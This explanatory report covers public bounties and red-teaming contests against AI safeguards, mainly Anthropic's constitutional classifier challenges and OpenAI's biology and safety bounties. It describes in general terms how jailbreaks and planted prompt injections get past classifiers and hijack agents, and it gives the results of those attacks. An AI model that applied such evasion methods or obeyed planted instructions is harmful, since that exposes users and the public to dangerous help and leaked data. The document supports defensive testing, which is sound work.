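# Public bounties and hacking challenges against AI safeguards

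## What does it mean to invite attacks on an AI safeguard?

On October 20, 2026, the security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents, which are systems that browse the web and act on a user's behalf. Contestants had to do this by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the prize money came from four AI developers (Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI).

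Developers invite attacks because they have to assume that some people will try to misuse their models, and they would rather learn of a weakness from someone they have paid than from the news. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Gray Swan's contest concerned indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker need not talk to the model but leaves instructions where an agent will come across them while doing a task for someone else.

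### What a safeguard is made of

The safeguards on a commercial model usually come in layers. The developer trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. It also adds classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Finally, it monitors accounts and suspends or bans customers who keep trying to get harmful outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses broadly similar categories: behavioral alignment, detection and intervention, and access control.

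A safeguard can have several layers. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes those around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier flags any conversation that touches on biology or hacking, and a second model then checks whether the response violates policy. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it generates an answer and can pause the answer partway through. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive abilities for users it has vetted.

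These layers can fail separately, which matters when designing a test. SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before the public release, including one with the biological classifiers switched off and one with no biological safeguards at all. On a benchmark of hazardous requests, the first version without classifiers refused only 2.1%, while earlier pre-release models, also tested without classifiers, had refused every request. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI sent a revised version that refused them all.

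Every version with full production safeguards had refused 100% of the same requests, because the classifiers blocked them. An outsider sending those requests to the finished product would have seen only refusals and could not have known that the layer underneath was nearly missing. The gap still mattered, because a jailbreak can get past classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

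### Safeguards and the machines behind them

A safeguard governs what people can get out of a model by using it. Keeping the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on the developer's servers is a different job, closer to ordinary computer security. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain a classifier, but it cannot undo the theft of the weights.

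Companies ask outsiders to test this infrastructure, mostly through separate programs. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) and a bug bounty among the ways it protects training environments and algorithmic secrets. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses in the company's defenses. OpenAI runs one bounty for security vulnerabilities and another for safety and abuse problems, and its staff transfer reports submitted to the wrong one.

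### Where bounties come from

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. According to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, few copied an early offer advertised in a magazine, but the browser company Netscape took up the idea in October 1995. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) reports that Netscape offered $1,000 to the first person to report any severe security bug in the test version of Navigator 2.0, and merchandise for lesser finds. Front-page coverage of flaws in its browser had hurt Netscape's reputation, and according to Safari Books Online's *Implementation Flaws*, the company's theory was that more scrutiny would improve the product. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) announced a $500 reward for critical bugs. *Incentives and Outcomes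 in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple now all run their own programs.

The US government followed in 2016 with Hack the Pentagon, which the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* likens to the programs at Facebook and Twitter. The figures in the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016) give a fair idea of the response to an open invitation. In less than four weeks, 1,410 participants attacked five public websites with the department's legal consent. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. Of the 1,189 reports, 138 (a little under one in eight) described valid flaws that nobody else in the program had already reported.

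Somebody has to find that one in eight by checking which incoming reports are real, new and serious. This work is called triage, and it accounts for a large part of the cost of running a bounty. The whole pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, quoted in *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016), said that hiring an outside firm in the usual way would have cost more than $1 million. His estimate shows that the bounty was cheap, but no such audit took place, so it is unknown whether a hired firm would have found the same flaws. The department also acknowledged that it had tried the idea only on public-facing websites, which are far from its most sensitive systems.

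### Five ways of letting outsiders in

The simplest arrangement is a channel where anyone can report a flaw without being paid for it. AI has many such channels, and they work rather poorly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, some attached to paid programs, and found that many AI researchers did not know which ones existed or which applied to the flaw they had found. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

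A standing bug bounty pays for findings, so it needs rules about which findings qualify. The scope of a program is the set of systems and kinds of flaw that outsiders may test and be paid for. Scope can be narrower than the program's name suggests. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty, for example, it excluded jailbreaks and directed people interested in them to private campaigns. Rules may also include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith within the rules. Without one, a researcher who breaks a safeguard may look like a customer violating the terms of service.

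A public challenge has a closing date. If it offers prizes for making a system break its rules, it is a red-teaming competition, such as Gray Swan's. Anthropic's 2025 challenge, which asked the public to break its classifiers, also ran for a limited time. An invite-only bounty offers the same kind of prizes but screens entrants first. OpenAI (2026) runs one for universal jailbreaks in biology, and everyone it accepts signs a nondisclosure agreement. In commissioned testing, the developer picks a team and arranges its access, as OpenAI did with SecureBio.

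| Arrangement | Who may enter | What is in scope | What counts as success | What may be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid reporting channel | Anyone who comes across a flaw | Depends on the channel: one company's products, or any AI system | There is nothing to win; the recipient decides whether the flaw is real | Often the flaw itself: 9 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow public disclosure |
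| Standing bug bounty | The public, under posted rules | Listed kinds of flaw; in OpenAI's safety program, hijacked agents and evaded bans, for example | A valid flaw within the rules; a hijacking must work at least half the time in that program | Whatever the program's rules allow |
| Public challenge | Anyone who signs up before it closes | A version of the system set up for the contest | Making the system break a stated rule | The organizer decides for each contest |
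| Invite-only bounty | Applicants whom the company accepts | Usually one kind of harm in named models | For GPT-5.5, one prompt that got answers to all five test questions without setting off moderation | Very little: at OpenAI, entrants sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| Commissioned testing | A team the company picks | Whatever the company opens up, sometimes with safeguards off | There is no prize; the team reports what it found | Varies by agreement; SecureBio published a summary and a full report after the release |

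OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a prompt to get all five answers without alerting the moderation system, so the entrant had to beat both the model's training and the monitoring. A contest that counted any forbidden answer as a win would be easier.

The table shows a trade-off between how many people take part and how much they get to see. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the company's public site has its safeguards on, while its private contests sometimes use models without them, for vetted participants under nondisclosure agreements. A crowd brings ideas that a hired team might never have (the best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne). But only people to whom the developer gives access to each layer separately can tell which layer is stopping attacks.

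### Kerckhoffs's principle, and how far it applies

The case for letting strangers attack a defense is older than software. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher should not need to be secret and should do no harm if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay hidden, and a key is short and easy to change. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same point, writing that designers should assume "the enemy knows the system."

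The opposite approach is security through obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a defense works or where it is weak. Engineers generally accept obscurity as an extra layer but don't trust it as the main defense, because a secret design tends to leak eventually and replacing a whole design is much harder than replacing a key.

Inviting attacks is a way to find out whether a safeguard has held because it is well designed or because few capable people have tried to break it. In the second case, a crowd competing for prize money should break it fairly quickly, so if it survives, its owner has some reason to credit the design.

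Kerckhoffs's principle applies only loosely to AI, though. Kerckhoffs imagined an enemy who has the complete machine, whereas the typical contestant can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs, without being given the classifier or its training data. A safeguard can therefore survive a public challenge partly because its workings are secret. A classifier also has nothing quite like a key, a small secret that the owner can replace after a leak.

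Cryptographers publicize broken ciphers so that people will stop using them, but publishing a working universal jailbreak for dangerous biology is hazardous until the developer has fixed it. OpenAI's biology bounty compromises by opening the safeguard to attack but keeping the results private.

In Kerckhoffs's terms, model weights look like the key, the one thing that has to stay secret when the enemy knows everything else. But unlike with a key, the owner gains nothing by changing them after a theft, because the stolen copy still works.

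### What an invitation can cost

Inviting attacks may also make attacks more likely. Target-painting means drawing attackers to a system by publicizing its strength or inviting attempts on it. A company that offers a large reward for getting past a particular filter publicly signals that the filter guards something valuable, and not everyone who hears this will report what they find. The effect depends on how much attention the system already gets. An invitation probably adds little risk for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, which attackers already know about, but it might draw attackers to an internal server that few outsiders have heard of.

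The benefit of inviting attacks is the information it produces, but some of that information reaches attackers. Net defensive information is what defenders learn from an invitation minus what attackers learn from it. Suppose an entrant finds a jailbreak and reports it. The developer gains if it would not otherwise have found the flaw soon and if it can fix it. Attackers gain if the method gets out before the fix, or if it also works on other companies' models. Some flaws do affect many AI systems, and Longpre and colleagues found that the organizations that receive reports do not pass them on to one another by default, so a flaw that one developer has fixed may remain in other companies' models.

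Public challenges also teach people how to attack AI safeguards. Gray Swan's new site has beginner challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate could probably become "pretty competent without years and years of experience." This is good for defenders as long as most of the people who learn there stay on their side, and Gray Swan does invite its top performers into paid testing work. Patched flaws, leaked methods and newly trained attackers can't be measured in a common unit, so any judgment of whether the challenges help more than they harm has to rest on partial evidence.

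This raises two questions. The first is whether inviting attacks leaves defenders better off, given what attackers also learn. The second is whether developers could use such invitations to test the protection of model weights, where one unreported successful attack could be impossible to undo.

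## What happened when Anthropic challenged the public to break its classifiers?

In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of its Claude model protected by classifiers on a public web page and invited anyone to break it. Nobody finished the challenge in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. The company had already run an invite-only bounty on an earlier version of the classifiers, and it has since run more on later versions. It published figures for most of these tests, which show in unusual detail what a developer can learn by inviting attacks and how much the results depend on what it counts as a success.

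### How the classifiers work

The safeguard starts from a list of written rules, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The rules name kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. The chemistry rules, for example, list acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The harmless list is meant to keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions a chemical.

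A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse then writes the training examples, which are questions on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers train on the same content in many forms. It also adds attacks generated by another model and harmless questions from contractors. Because most of the data is generated from the rules, the company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

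This training produces two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt. The output classifier runs while the model writes its answer. After every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a set threshold. The researchers train it to recognize harmful answers early by comparing its estimate with the correct label at every token in an example answer.

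A company chooses the threshold at which its classifiers block a message. A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions, so a company can make its classifiers look very strong in a contest by setting the threshold so low that customers wouldn't tolerate it.

### The invite-only bounty

Anthropic first tested the system through a bug bounty. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards the company had not yet released. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, helped run the program. An earlier invite-only bounty had covered safety problems in Anthropic's released models.

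Anthropic would turn down reports of one-off flaws, such as a model once giving out credit card details in a way nobody could repeat, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global affairs, told Axios that people broadly accepted that every model then in use could be jailbroken to some extent. If so, Anthropic would have learned little from paying for each new example.

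About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The participants knew how the system was built, which partly meets Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the design, but they had no direct access to the classifiers for experiments.

Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted toward a payment if it earned half the unguarded model's score. For most of the program, participants could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

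None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers required only half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nine reports contained more than six answers by that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all of their reports. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because payments rose with the number of questions answered.

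Anthropic usually says that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the classifiers, which is the low end of an uncertain estimate from usage logs. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, which they acknowledge may have made it too high.

One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward. This was one of the program's more useful finds, because testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

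The grading turned out to be weak too. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the checklist rather than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. If they are right, the count of answered questions overstates the damage. But they built both the defense and the grading, so an outsider might want to check their reading of the answers before accepting it.

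The biggest qualification is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Anthropic had chosen robustness over usability. The bounty therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand a couple of hundred motivated people for two months, but that filter refused too many requests to be sold as a product.

### A version that customers could use

Anthropic then revised the system, greatly lengthening the list of harmless content, resetting the thresholds and varying the training examples more. It built the new classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. Unlike the prototype, the new classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

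Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's public post about the work, describes another test, which used 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the same improvements to the original, broader rules, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype.

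However, a fixed list of prompts can't adapt to a defense the way a person can. Participants had attacked a system too strict for practical use, and Sharma and colleagues note that they had never targeted the improved, usable classifiers.

### The week of the public demo

The public demo opened on February 3, 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. To pass a level, entrants had to get a detailed answer from a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. An automated grader told them whether they had passed. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week so that entrants had a fixed target.

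The challenge began without a prize. On February 5, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody finished for five days, but there was no prize during the first two.

On February 9, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had broken through all eight levels. Leike added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, The Decoder (2025) reported, but someone had found one by the time the demo closed on February 10. Anthropic's final count was 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work.

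Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova was the first to do so with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. These two wins earned the $30,000 on offer. Anthropic then added $25,000 for the other two entrants who had finished, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, bringing the total to $55,000.

Anthropic counted only the team's jailbreak as fully universal. It called Senft-Grupp's borderline because the jailbreak needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. These distinctions seem reasonable, but Anthropic drew them itself after seeing the entries, and it could have reported either one or two universal jailbreaks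 depending on how it judged Senft-Grupp's.

Anthropic's count of 339 participants appears to leave out people who tried the first question and failed, because its chart of the levels shows the same number of users passing that question. Two users passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

Anthropic checked the grader afterward and found that it had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most affected users ran it again. The company calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the entries of the two users who had stopped one level short.

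Entrants broke the demo but not the prototype, even though the demo took about 3,700 hours and the invite-only phase probably took more. The grader may explain part of the difference, because entrants in the demo could find out at once whether an answer was good enough, while those in the earlier program had one retry. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no grader and would have to find out by following the instructions. The demo also had fewer questions, all on one subject. And if it used the revised classifiers, as its subject suggests, they were far more permissive than the prototype. Because several things changed at once, these two results don't show how much each one mattered.

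Anthropic also argues that in normal operation it would have watched for users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the defense when it found a weakness. This is fair, but it means the demo tested only one layer of the company's safeguards and didn't show how quickly the company would have noticed the winners.

### Should only a universal jailbreak count?

On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that he was disappointed Anthropic had defined success as finding a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

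Anthropic chose this criterion because it is mainly worried about people without scientific training who might use a model to carry out a process they could never manage alone. Sharma and colleagues argue in the paper that such a person would need detailed answers to nearly all of the many questions that come up along the way. The answers would also have to be reliable, because a novice can't tell which ones are wrong. A universal jailbreak would meet these needs, unlike one that unlocks a few scattered answers.

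They illustrate the argument with a simple model in which an attacker needs help with each step of a process. Using the best participant's record as a guide, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at any step, and partial information otherwise. The chance of getting full detail at every step falls quickly as the number of steps grows. For ten steps, it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

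The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent and equally hard, which the researchers themselves call a simplification. Some of the bounty's ten questions were much easier to get answered than others. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question at half detail, and only four on the hardest. A jailbreak's usefulness to an attacker depends on whether they could manage the blocked steps without help. A trained chemist who is stuck on one step needs only one answer, so a jailbreak that provides it is as useful to that person as a universal one. Anthropic's criterion is meant for novices and fits them much better than it fits trained chemists.

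The paper also uses the word "universal" somewhat loosely. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a field, but its headline result concerns jailbreaks that got answers to all ten questions. Nine reports got at least seven answers at half detail. Whether seven out of ten is a vast majority is debatable, but readers told only that nobody found a universal jailbreak would not guess that anyone came so close.

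On the other hand, counting every forbidden answer would exaggerate the danger. The demo's first question asked about protective precautions for someone working with a nerve agent. When Willison put the same question to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it answered without a jailbreak and added a disclaimer. Judging by the participant count, all 339 participants seem to have got the demo to answer this question, but they learned nothing from it that they couldn't have learned from another chatbot.

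Willison's objection therefore applies strongly to the headline but less to the program behind it. Anthropic paid for partial successes in the invite-only phase and published how many questions each report had answered. For the demo, it published how many people had passed each level. Readers can learn a good deal about the gaps from these figures.

### What Anthropic changed afterward

When Anthropic announced the results on February 13, it said it would keep analyzing them and use its findings in later versions. The only fix it described at the time was to the grader.

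Anthropic's next bounty was invite-only again. It ran until May 18, 2025 and offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) said it kept the program small so it could respond to submissions quickly. The company was preparing the classifiers for models that might need the stricter protections in its safety policy.

On May 22, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty covering the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks drew out information about biological threats. This was sensible because a bounty otherwise brings in jailbreaks only from people who want to take part.

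*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of later changes. The older classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, and more testing had shown that an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier," which evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

This made the system more robust, but it also required about 50% more computation than the last generation, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce that. In the final design, every conversation is screened by a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05%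 of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The researchers had people attack each design in turn. They set eight target questions and called a flaw high-risk if one attack got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Each attempt in the table is one query to the system, so a single bounty submission could have taken thousands of attempts.

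| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Jailbreaks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The most worrying result is in the first row. Testers of the older design found four jailbreaks that worked on every question, after an average of 27 hours by their own reports. The public demo had turned up only one, so a company that stopped testing after the demo would have underestimated how vulnerable its classifiers were.

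Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version (third row), but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether a bounty turns up a jailbreak evidently depends on who enters it.

Testers found one high-risk flaw in the final version, in 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced three or four. The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. The researchers also changed the questions and how they paid testers partway through the series, so the results for different generations are not strictly comparable.

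A successful jailbreak may be less useful than it looks because it can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 and measured its performance on a test of graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that a better attack might get past the classifiers and leave more of the model's ability intact.

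Anthropic promised to use the results of the public demo, and eleven months later it described a better system. The demo probably helped, since some of the attacks that Anthropic listed afterward closely resemble the ones that the new design addresses. But the company attributes the redesign to "additional adversarial testing" and does not trace any particular change to the demo. In the 2026 post, it presents the 2025 contest mainly as evidence that the old classifiers had worked fairly well.

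Better classifiers protect only the traffic that goes through them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Outsiders attacking the guarded product could not have discovered this gap.

### Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

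Anthropic faced the question of partial jailbreaks again with Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it released on June 9, 2026. It had held another external bounty before the release, and SecurityWeek reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. In its launch announcement, Anthropic conceded that it had made the safeguards stricter than it would have liked, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests. It had made the same trade-off to a much greater degree in the 2024 prototype.

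A researcher soon claimed publicly to have jailbroken the model. Kovacs reported that Anthropic reviewed the examples and rejected the claim, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A second case had far larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

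Anthropic described the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The finding would not have won a prize by the standard of the 2025 demo, but because of it the company's newest model was off the market for more than two weeks.

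Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for grading jailbreaks that are not universal, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft it published in July 2026 runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for how much a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily it could be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets a 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5.

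Universality is now one of four considerations, at least for hacking. The draft also lets reviewers raise a rating above the calculated score, but never lower it. One listed reason for raising a rating is that a narrow or unreliable jailbreak exposes a serious new flaw in widely used software.

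## Who may take part in AI bounties, what is paid and what may be published?

Since July 2025 OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology, much like Anthropic's invite-only ones. Anthropic published detailed figures from its first such bounty, but OpenAI appears to have published no results.

The two companies tested similar safeguards in similar ways, so the difference comes mostly from their choices about secrecy. Rules about eligibility and payment also affect what a company learns from a bounty. It learns nothing from people it turns away, and it probably won't hear much about flaws it has said it won't pay for.

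### OpenAI's biology bounties

The series began with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. Entrants needed a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September with the same format, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. In April 2026 OpenAI opened a bounty for GPT-5.5, cut the number of questions to five and accepted attacks only through Codex Desktop, its desktop app for coding. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward.

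| Round | Challenge | Named rewards | How people got in | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Ten questions | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak; $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts | Invitation, or an application with a track record and a 150-word plan | Nondisclosure agreement on prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten questions, without setting off moderation | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
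| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five questions, without setting off moderation, in Codex Desktop only | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (raised to $50,000 in July) | Invitation or application | Same as for ChatGPT agent |
| Permanent program, July 2026 | A preset biology challenge; OpenAI did not announce the number of questions | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Rolling applications with name, affiliation and experience | Nondisclosure agreement |

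In every round, OpenAI has also kept the option of paying smaller amounts for partial success. But in 2026 it dropped the fixed $10,000 prize for getting all the answers with several prompts, so any payment to an entrant who needs two prompts to get all five answers is now at OpenAI's discretion. Simon Willison complained that Anthropic's demo counted only universal jailbreaks as success, and his complaint applies at least as well here.

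OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how many people entered any of these rounds, how long they spent or whether anyone won. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone did, since a company might double a prize to make people try harder after nobody won, or to attract more entries after earlier ones proved useful.

### Who gets in

OpenAI invites people from a list of trusted biology testers and reviews applications from everyone else. It has good reason to check who enters, because a successful entrant would have a working jailbreak and a set of dangerous answers.

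Screening can exclude capable people because a company has to guess who will be good at breaking safeguards. The Melbourne lawyer who outperformed everyone else on Gray Swan's original site might not have looked promising on a form that asked for a track record in AI testing, security or biology. OpenAI has since shortened its form, so applicants no longer submit a plan, but they are still asked for their affiliation and experience.

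The permanent program lets researchers apply at any time, although only the models in scope at that point count. Each of the early rounds covered one model, and the GPT-5.5 round allowed testing only from April 28 to July 27, 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Anyone who thought of a new attack after a round closed had to wait for another one.

Opening a bounty to everybody creates extra work, mainly in triage, and AI has added to it. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which is separate from its AI bounty, after what *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) described as a flood of AI submissions. Organizers who know their entrants can exclude those who waste their time, but the organizers of a public program have to read many worthless reports first.

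### What counts as a finding

OpenAI used to think that bounties were a poor way to deal with safety problems. Its first bug bounty, launched in 2023, offered between $200 and $20,000 for security flaws, but the company asked researchers to report safety problems with its models through a separate form. It said such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

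This objection is reasonable. A programmer can fix an ordinary bug by changing the faulty code and then check that the attack no longer works. But a developer that retrains a model to resist one jailbreak may find that a slightly different wording still gets through, and could end up paying for a long series of near-copies of the same jailbreak.

In March 2026 OpenAI nevertheless opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public. Most of the scope concerns agents. OpenAI pays for attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak the user's data or do something harmful, and for cases where OpenAI's agents take forbidden actions on its website at scale. It also accepts reports of leaked proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and of ways to evade bans or its controls on automated use.

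Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are getting a model to use rude language or to return information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI will consider a reward for flaws that aren't on its list if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps," requirements that reflect its 2023 objection.

OpenAI seems to have kept its view of what a bounty is good for while finding more safety problems that fit, probably largely because of agents. If a stranger's hidden instructions make an agent send out its user's private files, an innocent person is harmed, as with an ordinary security flaw, and OpenAI may be able to fix the problem by changing a specific permission or check. Universal jailbreaks are harder to fix, but OpenAI considers them important enough to pay for in private campaigns.

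OpenAI's rule that a hijacking must work at least half the time saves it from investigating flukes, but looks too strict. An attacker who plants instructions on a busy web page may reach thousands of agents, and could do a lot of damage with an attack that works one time in ten. A researcher who finds such an attack is not guaranteed payment.

Google has set much the same limits. An older version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features," so Google often has to limit large-scale exploitation of a feature it doesn't want to remove. That program covered AI products for about two years. In October 2025 Google gave them a separate bounty, partly because researchers had been confused about the scope, as two of its security managers conceded in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reported that jailbreaks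 do not qualify for the new program.

Google has rejected jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing them all may be impossible. The first reason is sound for rude language, which nobody else has to read, but weak for biological weapons, where the user is the attacker and the victims are other people. The second is harder to dismiss, but it is a reason not to pay for every jailbreak, and a company can instead pay only for universal ones.

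### How other companies set their scope

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) checked how common these choices are. They took 264 AI companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bounty platforms, company websites and a standard file in which websites post security contacts. They found policies or contact details for 168 of the companies. For the 48 whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they also compared archived versions to see how the rules had changed. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 excerpts and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement).

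About 40% of the companies ran a paid bounty of some kind, but most companies had no rules specific to AI flaws. Of these, 115 had a policy or contact address that didn't cover AI flaws, and 103 either had no channel or refused such reports. Only 46 companies addressed AI flaws constructively. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, gave researchers real guidance, 29 mostly added AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight sent people to a separate, unpaid channel.

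The researchers also counted how often policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
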